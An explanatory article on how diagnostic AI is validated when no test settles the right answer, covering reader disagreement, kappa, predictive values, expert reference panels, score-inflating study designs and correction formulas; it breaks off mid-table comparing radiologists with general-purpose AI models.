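# Validating and accepting diagnostic AI when no test can settle the right answer

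## Why a diagnosis has no pass/fail test

Diagnostic AI is software that analyzes a patient's medical data, most often an image, and returns a statement about disease. It might report that a chest X-ray shows fluid around a lung or that a mammogram needs a closer look. Developers usually build it by training a machine-learning model on many labeled past cases. Before anyone relies on such a system, someone must gather evidence about how well it works (validation) and decide that it is good enough to use (acceptance). Most of engineering bases that decision on tests with known right answers, but in diagnosis the right answer is often an expert's opinion. Other experts may disagree, and the patient's true condition may never be known.

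Five radiologists independently read each of the 500 chest X-rays in the test set of CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. They marked nine findings as present or absent, and the majority vote became the answer key. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three further radiologists with that key. The three matched it about 95% of the time when the original five had been unanimous, but 63% of the time, not far above a coin toss, when the five had split three to two. If an AI system reports a finding as absent when the original radiologists voted three to two that it was present, its answer counts as an error, even though two of the five gave the same answer.

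A programmer can check a sorting function with a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of a program. The test feeds in 3, 1, 2 and passes the function only if it returns 1, 2, 3. Software engineers call the means of deciding whether an output is correct a test oracle. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs lack one. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too hard in practice. Her examples included programs that people write because they do not know the answer. One workaround she discussed is a "pseudo-oracle", a second program written independently to the same specification. If the two outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but both programs can make the same mistake and agree.

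Both halves of Weyuker's definition apply in medicine. A biopsy can usually settle whether a lump is cancer, but doctors do not biopsy every patient with a faint shadow, so that oracle is unavailable for most images. For other findings, such as a hazy patch in a lung, there may be no procedure beyond looking at the image. Medicine therefore uses a reference standard, the best available method of deciding whether a patient has the condition, known in machine-learning papers as ground truth. A second radiologist resembles Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, except that when two radiologists disagree, neither has necessarily made a mistake.

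### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreement between readers, the clinicians who interpret images, is plain error. A reader can overlook a spot or misjudge it, and the clearest sign of this is a different answer when the same reader sees the same image again. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists read the same 65 lung CT scans twice, and each changed their answer on between 11 and 21 of them. Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, also change their answers. According to figures in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy again after six months repeated their diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and only 53% of cases of atypia, where cells look abnormal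 but do not amount to cancer. Lapses of attention should affect all three categories about equally, so the gap between 92% and 53% suggests that carelessness is not the only cause.

Often the image holds too little information. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without the patients' histories. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements and traced many of them to the missing history. Infection, fluid from a failing heart, and bleeding can all fill the lung's air spaces and can look alike on an X-ray, but in daily practice the radiologist knows whether the patient has a fever. Poor image quality also adds uncertainty. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) recorded 501 radiologists and trainees talking through chest X-rays. Hedges such as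 "may" or "cannot exclude" appeared in 44% of readings of good images and 84% of readings of suboptimal ones.

It is less clear how much the history would help. Sharma and colleagues also looked at images where at least one reader mentioned the clinical context and at least one did not. Readers who mentioned it agreed with the original hospital report only 1.4 percentage points more often, and they did worse on 27% of the images. This is a rough measure, since a reader may know the history without mentioning it and the original report is one radiologist's opinion. Still, it is a reason not to attribute every disagreement to missing context.

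The third source is the disease category, which may not have a sharp boundary. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, uses the example of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in bone marrow. Under the World Health Organization's 2022 criteria, the diagnosis requires that clonal plasma cells, the offspring of a single abnormal cell, make up at least 10% of the marrow. But plasma cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced haematologists classify the borderline ones differently. In Gitau's view, these haematologists apply slightly different versions of a professional standard that nobody has fully written down, so none of them is simply wrong.

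A small invented count shows what this can do. Say a sample of 500 marrow cells contains 47 clear plasma cells and 6 doubtful ones. A haematologist who rejects the doubtful cells reports 9.4%, and a colleague who accepts them reports 10.6%, on the other side of the line. A sharper microscope would not help, because they already see the same cells. (The sources also mix. Even if the two agreed on every cell, random samples of 500 from a marrow with exactly 10% plasma cells would mostly give anything from 7.4% to 12.6%, which is a shortage of information.)

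The sources are worth separating because each has a different remedy. More readers, or better-trained ones, reduce error. The patient's history, another scan, a biopsy or months of follow-up can supply missing information. When an edge is blurred, somebody has to choose where to draw the line and give reasons, and another group of experts could reasonably choose differently.

### How much clinicians disagree

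The best-known measurement of diagnostic agreement comes from pathology. In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, Elmore, Longton and Carney (2015) reported on 115 practising US pathologists who each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240. Three leading specialists had first diagnosed all 240 independently, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each. The 115 pathologists matched the reference in 75.3% of 6,900 interpretations. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue without atypia, 84% for DCIS and 48% for atypia.

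The overall figure overstates the problem in ordinary practice because the researchers deliberately included many atypia and DCIS cases, and the specimens were relatively difficult. The differences between categories are more informative, as is the fact that the three specialists agreed unanimously on only 180 of the 240 cases before they met. In one invasive case, two of them had missed a tiny focus of invasion, an error the group corrected when it looked again and confirmed the invasion. With atypia, there is less to find by looking again, because it lies in the middle of a continuum from benign to malignant.

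A biopsy does not always settle the diagnosis. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which pathologists agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.5).

Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two readers. Its purpose is to subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce:

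κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same number of positive and negative answers but assigned them to cases at random. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 patients' X-rays for pneumonia. Each reports it in 10 patients, but only 5 of those patients are the same. They agree on those 5 and on 85 negatives, so p_o = 0.90. By chance, both would say "yes" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and "no" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so p_e = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

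A kappa of 0.44 sounds less reassuring than 90% agreement, and real studies show a similar gap between the two measures. In *Inter-observer variation in the interpretation of chest radiographs for pneumonia* (2004), local and university radiologists agreed on 218 of 243 patients (89.7%), with a kappa of 0.53. In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, radiologists and clinicians agreed on whether the image was normal for 88% of 240 X-rays, with a kappa of 0.59. They agreed on cavities, the holes that tuberculosis can leave in a lung, for 82%, with a kappa of 0.31.

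Kappa also depends on how researchers frame the question. The table gives values for three findings: atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), lung opacity (any area whiter than it should be) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Fytas and colleagues measured agreement on both their Cambridge X-rays and a US collection called MIMIC-CXR.

| Finding | Fytas and colleagues, Cambridge | Fytas and colleagues, MIMIC-CXR | Sharma and colleagues |
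|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The two teams used different versions of kappa and gave their readers different tasks. Fytas and colleagues gave radiologists the image alone and a form on which they could answer "uncertain". Sharma and colleagues' readers spoke freely, often with the patient's history available, and the researchers then extracted the findings they had named. We therefore can't give a single figure for how far radiologists agree about atelectasis. The ranking of findings varies less between the studies, with agreement on fluid around the lung well above agreement on the vaguer categories. In Sharma and colleagues' data, kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with a visible edge, and only 0.30 for pneumonia. They attribute low agreement more to ambiguous labels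 than to rare diseases. A catch-all category called "pleural other" scored 0.23, partly because readers named the specific abnormality and skipped the umbrella term. Clearer definitions would fix that part of the problem, but they would not remove disagreement about findings that lie on a true continuum.

Specialists disagree about the vague categories even under favourable conditions. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, had 17 cardiothoracic radiologists review 1,000 X-rays, with three reading each image. Kappa exceeded 0.7 for nine of the twelve findings but was only 0.48 for airspace opacity. The design favoured agreement because the radiologists started from labels that a language model had suggested, and because the researchers compared each radiologist with a majority vote that included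 that radiologist's own vote.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Once a study has a reference standard, researchers can use it to count a system's errors. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. Most systems produce a score, and the operating point is the threshold above which the system flags a person. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

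A doctor with a flagged patient wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease, which neither figure gives. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who don't have it. Both depend on prevalence, the proportion of people tested who have the disease. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients tested by a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

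| Patients with the condition | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Correctly cleared | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 | 8.3% | 99.9% |

Every row describes the same system. At a prevalence of 1%, typical of screening, eleven of every twelve alarms are false, because a small error rate among 990 healthy people produces more alarms than a high hit rate among 10 sick ones. Elangovan and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to doctors. An expert who sides with the majority 90% of the time also has a positive predictive value of 8% when one case in a hundred is positive.

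Every number in such a table also depends on someone having correctly sorted the patients into those with the condition and those without. Fytas and colleagues sorted theirs twice, once from the images and once from the written hospital reports. Of the 165 patients who had atelectasis according to the images, 123 were not positive according to the reports. A system that reproduced the image labels perfectly would have a positive predictive value of 100% against the images and, if anything short of a positive report counts as negative, about 25% against the reports. Settling on a reference by panel, and scoring a system when the panel disagrees, are therefore large subjects of their own.

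### What the products do, and who accepts them

The harm a wrong answer can do depends on how the answer is used. A detection aid marks suspicious spots on an image that a clinician reads anyway. A triage tool reorders the queue so that urgent cases, such as a suspected brain haemorrhage, reach the radiologist first. If it misses one, the patient waits longer, but somebody still looks at the scan. An independent reader gives its own assessment alongside a human's. It can take the place of one of the two radiologists who read every mammogram in double reading, a common practice in European breast screening. Other products draft a report for a radiologist to correct and sign. These are even harder to test, because many different reports on the same image can be acceptable. In autonomous release, the result goes out without a clinician reviewing that case, so a miss may go unnoticed until the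 patient falls ill.

Most of these products belong to radiology. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the list of AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by June 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of 1,614 authorizations, or 76.2%. However, new versions of a product appear as separate entries, and about a quarter of the list is imaging equipment, such as scanners and ultrasound machines with built-in AI, which may sharpen a picture without offering a diagnosis.

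An FDA authorization is the first of three separate acceptance decisions. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a product for a stated use, and judges the product on its average performance or its similarity to earlier products. Of the listed authorizations, 96.2% went through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Novel devices of low to moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and high-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

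After authorization, a hospital still has to decide whether to use the product on its own patients, with its own scanners and staff. Alshahrani cautions that the FDA list records regulatory activity, not adoption, use or outcomes. The system in the table might well deserve its authorization, and a hospital that treats patients with symptoms, 10% of whom have the disease, could find it useful. But a screening clinic where 1% of patients have the disease could reasonably turn it down, because its radiologists would have to review 99 false alarms to find 9 cases.

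The clinician makes the last decision, which is whether to accept one result for one patient. A high test score gives limited help here because, according to Gitau, it shows average agreement with a particular consensus on a particular sample, with images acquired under particular conditions. Gitau wants a human to make the final decision but warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment would have been better. At the hospital with 10% prevalence, a clinician looking at a flagged X-ray starts from even odds that the flag is correct. She may also know things the table doesn't include, such as that the patient had lung surgery last week or that the same shadow was there a year ago.

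## How expert panels set the reference answer

When no biopsy or later illness shows which patients have the condition, researchers usually have several experts read the images, then combine the experts' answers into a reference standard. How they run the panel can change a system's measured sensitivity by more than ten percentage points.

### From separate readings to one answer

Researchers first choose the readers, ideally people with more training in the task than the clinicians who will use the system. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* (2026), three specialists in dental imaging, each with over ten years' experience, set the reference for a test of ChatGPT-5 on X-rays of tooth roots. An odd number of readers prevents ties in a yes-or-no vote.

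Studies differ in what they let the panel see. Experts with the whole medical record are more likely to reach the right diagnosis, but they may expect the system to report findings that the image alone does not show. The three chest radiologists in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024) had the patient's history and the original report, but no CT scans and no earlier or later X-rays. The two experts in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), a study of bleeding in the brain, had everything, including past scans and the first radiologist's conclusion. Showing the original report is risky if the study also scores the radiologist who wrote it, because the panel then starts from that radiologist's answer.

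The organizers should also hide the AI's output from the panel, a precaution called blinding, and hide the panelists' answers from one another until everyone has finished. The dental study did both and also shuffled the images.

Researchers then have to settle the disagreements between readers, by majority vote or by adjudication. A majority vote takes the answer that more than half the readers gave. In adjudication, the readers discuss the case or send it to another, usually more senior, expert. Many studies combine the two. The dental specialists discussed each disputed X-ray and fell back on a two-to-one vote if they still disagreed. A vote can fail to produce a majority when there are more than two possible answers. In the 2024 chest study, readers placed each X-ray in one of five categories from normal (1) to critical (5), and if no two of them agreed, the researchers took the average.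 An X-ray rated 1, 3 and 5 would therefore enter the reference as a 3, "clinically relevant", although two of the three experts had chosen other categories.

Many studies use a less thorough procedure. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers the published evidence for 36 eye-imaging products approved by regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States. Of the 167 datasets used to measure diagnostic accuracy, 29 had one grader, 43 had two and 41 had three or more. The number was not reported for the other 54. Most studies gave the graders' profession, but many described their experience only with words such as "trained" or "expert".

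### What discussion adds to a vote

Google researchers who had built an AI system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, at first tested it against majority votes. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, examined what discussion would change. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every image on which they differed until they agreed. Measured against the final grades, each specialist alone had found between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote had found 88%. The other 12% emerged only in discussion. (The specialists helped to write the consensus that served as their own yardstick, so these figures show how far discussion moved the panel. They can't show that it moved toward the truth.)

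Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a retina specialist then looked for the cause of each of the 193 disagreements between their majority vote and the consensus. Missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, accounted for 36%. Another 20% were artefacts, such as dust on the lens, and 16% were disagreements about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage. A colleague can resolve many of these by pointing at the image. But the retina specialists also found ambiguities in the grading scale itself, and had to agree on sharper definitions before they could finish. They said afterwards that they had worked more precisely than clinicians do in everyday practice. Improvements to the algorithm were easier to see when it was compared with the grades reached by discussion than with those reached by majority vote.

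Krause and colleagues had only one panel of specialists, so they could not tell whether a second would have reached the same consensus. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) used two panels in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. They took 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India, deliberately including many abnormal ones, and divided nine US board-certified radiologists into a group of four and a group of five. Three radiologists drawn at random from each group read each X-ray, giving six independent readings per X-ray. The radiologists looked for six findings: airspace opacity (a hazy or white patch in the lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), fractures, nodules and pneumothorax.

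Each panel of three then discussed its disagreements on a website. The readers took turns in random order, leaving a label and written comments without knowing who the others were. After two rounds, a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. Anonymity was meant to prevent a dominant colleague from swaying the others, a known weakness of consensus meetings. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023) lists "strong personalities" among the factors that can change a test's measured accuracy.

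Since nobody knew the true answers, Duggan and colleagues measured how well the two panels agreed with each other. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. The table compares the agreement between two single readers with the agreement between two panels, for three ways of forming a panel's answer.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
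|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voting did better than single readers on every finding. Discussion then helped a good deal with fractures and oedema, barely with cardiomegaly, and not at all with airspace opacity. According to the paper's abstract, discussion also improved agreement on pneumothorax, but all of that gain came from voting.

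Readers disagreed because some of them overlooked subtle fractures. Once one reader points to the crack, the others usually accept it, so the "any reader" rule did as well as discussion. The rule suits findings that readers often miss but rarely report by mistake. Suppose each of three readers independently spots 60% of subtle fractures and wrongly reports one in 5% of healthy patients. A majority vote finds 65% of the fractures, with false alarms in under 1% of healthy patients. The "any reader" rule finds 94%, with false alarms in 14%.

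Readers judging oedema have to decide where minimal fluid becomes significant, and discussion gives a panel the chance to agree on one threshold. With opacities, readers could see the patch but disagreed about what it was. Agreement on nodules fell after discussion, largely because one panel began answering "hedge" where it might have said "absent", and the researchers counted a hedge as present. Duggan and colleagues recommend the "any reader" rule for fractures and, less strongly, for pneumothorax. For oedema and cardiomegaly, they suggest written thresholds followed by discussion. They say a majority vote may be enough for opacities and nodules, though another type of scan may be necessary.

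A unanimous panel may have agreed only on its own threshold for calling an X-ray positive. The two panels settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds, but for every finding except fractures, one panel still ended with 25 to 66 more positive X-rays than the other. In one case of suspected pneumothorax, the panels reached opposite conclusions after discussion.

### Mistakes the whole panel shares

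Two panels can also agree on a wrong answer. To check for this, researchers need cases where they know the answer from another source. Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, used chest X-rays from 50 patients with pathologist-confirmed lung cancer and 50 people with normal CT scans. Ten thoracic radiologists read the X-rays without knowing which were which. Panels of three experts, deciding by majority vote, found 65% of the cancers, while panels of seven found 67% and panels of nine found 68%.

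Extra voters should help more than that. If seven experts each found 70% of the cancers, about what the most experienced one managed, and each missed different ones, their majority vote would find 87%. The experts were evidently missing many of the same cancers, and 8 of the 50 were not visible on the X-ray at all. Discussion was no cure. Two groups that met to agree on their answers found 62% and 60%. (A statistical model that weighed the ten experts' votes did a little better, at 73%.)

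Huh and colleagues then scored ten other radiologists against both references. Working without AI, they had a sensitivity of 66% against pathology and 84% against the seven-expert vote. The vote had removed the hardest cancers from the list of positives, so the readers seemed to miss fewer. Their specificity fell from 94% against pathology to 88% against the vote, because spotting a cancer that the panel had missed counted as a false alarm. The commercial AI system's sensitivity likewise came out 4 to 15 percentage points too high and its specificity 10 to 18 points too low, depending on the type of panel.

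So a panel reference does not always favour AI. In this study it understated the benefit of AI assistance, which raised the radiologists' sensitivity by 6.4 points when measured against pathology but by only 2.8 points when measured against the panel's vote.

### Study designs that inflate the score

Other distortions come from how researchers handle awkward cases, and these more reliably make the system look better. The simplest approach is to exclude such cases. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for blood clots in the lung arteries, using CT scans of 600 patients at three hospitals in Xinjiang. The researchers excluded cases in which the panel's three senior radiologists could not confidently say whether the patient had a clot, and said they did this to avoid bias. But a hospital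 that buys the software will run it on such patients too.

Leaving contested cases out of a test can raise a system's score without any change to the system. A system that matched the radiologists in Elangovan and colleagues' study, scoring 95% on clear cases and 63% on contested ones, would score about 89% on a test of 80 clear and 20 contested cases. Removing the contested cases would raise its score to 95%.

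Dropping cases also raises the panel's measured agreement. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two trainees graded 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis and placed 23 in the scale's indeterminate grade. Their kappa on the yes-or-no question was 0.38 for all 50 images and 0.52 for the remaining 27. The study is weak evidence about clinicians, because its subjects were 51 high-school students who read the X-rays with and without AI, but it shows how hard scores are to interpret once cases are dropped. With AI, the students scored 80.8% on the 27 clear images, while answering "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%.

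The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that leaving out difficult cases makes performance look better than it is. It suggests calculating performance twice when the test itself gives equivocal results, once counting them as positive and once as negative. Evaluators can do the same with cases the expert panel could not decide. Baltay and colleagues did this, and the AI's benefit was not statistically significant either way.

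A more direct problem is incorporation bias, where the result under test helps to decide the reference. The 2025 commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticizes an extreme case in a study of dog and cat X-rays. The researchers had defined the right answer as the majority opinion of the radiologists and the AI, so the AI's own answer counted towards the reference. The influence is usually weaker. In the brain haemorrhage study, the experts assessed the AI's results in parallel with their own work on the reference, so the output could have influenced close calls. Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, show that the problem is avoidable. Their two senior radiologists set the reference without seeing the AI's output. They reviewed the output afterwards to classify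 its errors, and the researchers did not use that review in the reference.

Expert panels can save a great deal of time by re-examining only the cases where the AI and the original clinician differ. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 848 stomach biopsies from the National Health Service in Wales. If the AI agreed with the pathologist's report, the report stood as the reference. If not, at least two experts reviewed the case, knowing what the AI had found. The system detected all 40 cancers, for a reported sensitivity of 100%. But if the pathologist and the AI had both missed a cancer, the experts would not have reviewed the case, and it would have counted as a correct negative.

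Suppose 50 patients in a study have cancer. The pathologist and the AI both find 40 of them, the AI alone finds 3, the pathologist alone finds 2, and both miss 5. The experts review only the five cases where the two disagree, and get every one right. The reference now lists 45 cancers. The AI found 43 of these, so its measured sensitivity is 96%, but its true sensitivity is 43 out of 50, or 86%.

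The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from it, even if the reviewers are always right. For valid estimates, researchers also have to check at least a sample of the cases where the two agreed. The review can still help patients. In Wales, it found eight lesions that the original reports had missed, including a cancer that a pathologist had reported as a benign ulcer.

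### Leave-one-out panels

In studies that compare clinicians with AI, the readers being tested are often the only experts available to set the reference answer. If a reader's own vote counts toward the majority, as in the study by Wei and colleagues, that reader has an advantage when scored against it. A leave-one-out panel removes this advantage by scoring each reader against the others.

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, used this method on 6,904 photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists labelled every image without seeing the AI's output. The researchers scored each specialist, with or without AI screening, on the images where the other two agreed. They used the agreed label as the reference answer, so neither the specialist being scored nor the AI contributed to it.

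With only two judges, neither can outvote the other, so the method excludes every image on which they disagree. This removed at most 0.6% of the images for retinal vein occlusion, a blocked vein that usually leaves obvious signs, but between 6.1% and 11.6% for age-related macular degeneration, whose early stages are hard to tell from normal ageing. The method therefore brings back the exclusion of equivocal cases, especially for the disease with the least clear boundary.

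Park and colleagues acknowledge that excluding the images on which the judges disagreed may overstate both accuracy and the saving in work. The AI flagged 19.6% of all the images for macular degeneration but only 13.5% to 16.8% of those on which the judges agreed, so it sent a larger share of the contested images to a doctor. With the third specialist reading the flagged images, the AI-assisted process was right on 98.7% of the 6,101 images that had a reference. Its accuracy across all the images would be 87% if it was wrong on all 803 excluded images and 98.8% if it was right on all of them. The worst case is very unlikely, but the range shows how much uncertainty the exclusions leave. A leave-one-out panel also cannot catch the errors that Huh and colleagues found, where all the experts miss the same thing.

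### Agreement or accuracy

Given all this, some researchers argue that a score against a panel should not carry the name of accuracy. Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, hold that when the comparison falls short of a true reference standard, authors should drop "accuracy", "sensitivity" and "specificity" and report agreement. The FDA's guidance takes the same position and supplies the vocabulary. Let a be the number of cases that both the system and the panel call positive, b those that only the system calls positive, c those that only the panel calls positive, and d those that both call negative. Then:

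positive percent agreement = a / (a + c)

negative percent agreement = d / (b + d)

Positive and negative agreement are calculated the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but they measure agreement with the panel, and the patients it calls positive are not known to have the disease. The result also depends on whether the panel or the system is the reference. If the panel calls 50 cases positive, the system calls 60 positive and they share 45, the system's positive agreement with the panel is 90%, but the panel's positive agreement with the system is 75%.

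*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of AI that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots, reports that 33 of 44 studies used a human reading of the same image as their reference. The review also cites work on cadaver jaws in which readers of a single X-ray film found only 16% of the lesions visible under a microscope. A system that copied those readers perfectly would have 100% sensitivity when measured against their readings, but would miss about five in six of the lesions visible under a microscope.

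A reference standard does not have to be infallible, and the FDA leaves the choice of method to opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test. If researchers could report sensitivity only when the right answer was certain, they could report it for hardly any test. Where no reference standard exists, the FDA allows an expert panel to construct one, and allows sensitivity and specificity to be reported against it. The product's label should describe that standard clearly, and the panel should create it independently of the new test's results, ideally before the study collects any samples.

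How well an expert panel can set the reference answer depends on the condition. Doctors define the grades of diabetic retinopathy by what they can see on the retina, so careful specialists using written definitions come close to being the standard. Lung cancer is a growth in the tissue whether or not it shows on an X-ray, so a panel reading X-rays substitutes for a better test. The FDA's independence requirement also excludes some panels, whatever the disease. The Welsh pathologists knew what the AI had found when they settled the disputed biopsies, and in Xinjiang a disagreement with the AI was a reason to reopen the diagnosis.

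## Scoring a system when the experts disagree

Errors in a reference standard distort the score of any system measured against it, and the distortion can be far larger than the errors. For example, an expert with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity might read images from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. Researchers then use the expert's answers as the reference for testing an AI system whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The expert calls 135 patients positive (90 of the 100 sick ones and 45 of the 900 healthy ones). If the AI makes its mistakes independently of the expert, it flags 95% of those 90 sick patients and 5% of those 45 healthy ones, or about 88 of the 135, so its measured sensitivity is 65% instead of 95%.

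For the general formula, let Se and Sp stand for sensitivity and specificity, A for the AI, R for the reference and p for prevalence:

apparent sensitivity = [Se_A × Se_R × p + (1 − Sp_A)(1 − Sp_R)(1 − p)] / [Se_R × p + (1 − Sp_R)(1 − p)]

Apparent sensitivity is the share of patients whom both the AI and the expert call positive, divided by the share whom the expert calls positive. Most of the loss comes from the 45 healthy patients whom the expert called positive. An AI that made no mistakes would call all 45 negative and score 90 out of 135, or 67%, so the system's own errors lower its score by less than two points. The loss also depends on prevalence. With the same expert and the same AI, apparent sensitivity would be 90% if half the patients were sick, and 19% if only 1% were. Apparent specificity barely falls in the original example, to 94%, because healthy patients far outnumber the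 sick ones whom the expert missed.

### When the AI and the expert make the same mistakes

Two readers of the same image seldom err independently. An old scar may look like a tumour to both the expert and the AI, especially if the AI learned from labels that similar experts supplied. Suppose the AI's 45 false alarms are the same 45 healthy patients the expert flagged, and the 5 cases it misses are among the 10 the expert missed. The AI then flags all 135 patients on the expert's list, so its measured sensitivity is 100%, although its true sensitivity is 95%. The measured sensitivity falls as their errors overlap less, reaching 63% if the two never err on the same patient.

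In practice, experts and AI probably make some of the same errors. In Huh and colleagues' lung cancer study, the panel and the AI missed some of the same cases, which made the AI look more sensitive than it was. The 2026 study *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined close-up photographs of skin lesions that image-recognition networks consistently misclassified. Dermatologists also did worse on these images, which suggests that their errors were related to the networks'. Their agreement with the correct labels fell from a kappa of 0.61 on ordinary images to 0.08 on the difficult ones. Their agreement with one another, measured with a version of kappa for several readers, fell less, from 0.46 to 0.28. Poor image quality explained only part of the problem.

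If researchers know the reference's false-alarm rate, f = 1 − Sp_R, from earlier work, they can try to undo the damage with algebra:

true sensitivity = (share both call positive − f × share the AI calls positive) / (share the reference calls positive − f)

In the example this gives (0.08775 − 0.05 × 0.14) / (0.135 − 0.05) = 0.95, the correct sensitivity. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* lists seven correction methods for a reference with known error rates, one of which produces a range instead of a single figure. But the formula above assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the expert's, and even small departures from independence can noticeably change the result. If the AI repeats 5 of the expert's 45 false alarms, where chance alone would produce about 2, the corrected sensitivity is 98%. If it repeats all 45, the corrected sensitivity is 151%, which researchers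 can at least recognize as an error because sensitivity can't exceed 100%.

### The coin-toss model

Researchers rarely know a panel's error rates, but they often know how its votes split. Elangovan and colleagues built a simple model on this. If a share p of experts give the majority answer on a case, then another expert from the same pool should give that answer with probability p. Matching the reference becomes a toss of a biased coin, and the expert's expected accuracy equals the agreement rate. For N cases with the same agreement rate, the chance of getting at least r right is:

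P(at least r right) = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from r to N

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of N. With 100 cases and 60% agreement, an expert should score about 60, give or take 5. The chance of scoring 80 or more is about one in 60,000. At 90% agreement, that chance is above 99%. So a specialist's score of 60% on a test full of contested cases is no evidence of incompetence, and flipping a fair coin would score only about ten points lower. Chance affects scores more on small tests. With ten cases at 60% agreement, an expert has a 17% chance of getting eight or more right.

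The model's predictions fit the scores of the three extra radiologists who read the CheXpert X-rays. Elangovan and colleagues also gave the images to several general-purpose AI models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, which newer versions have since replaced. The table shows accuracy on three findings, grouped by how the original five radiologists voted. "Support devices" are things such as tubes and pacemakers.

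| Finding | Vote | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 3–2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |
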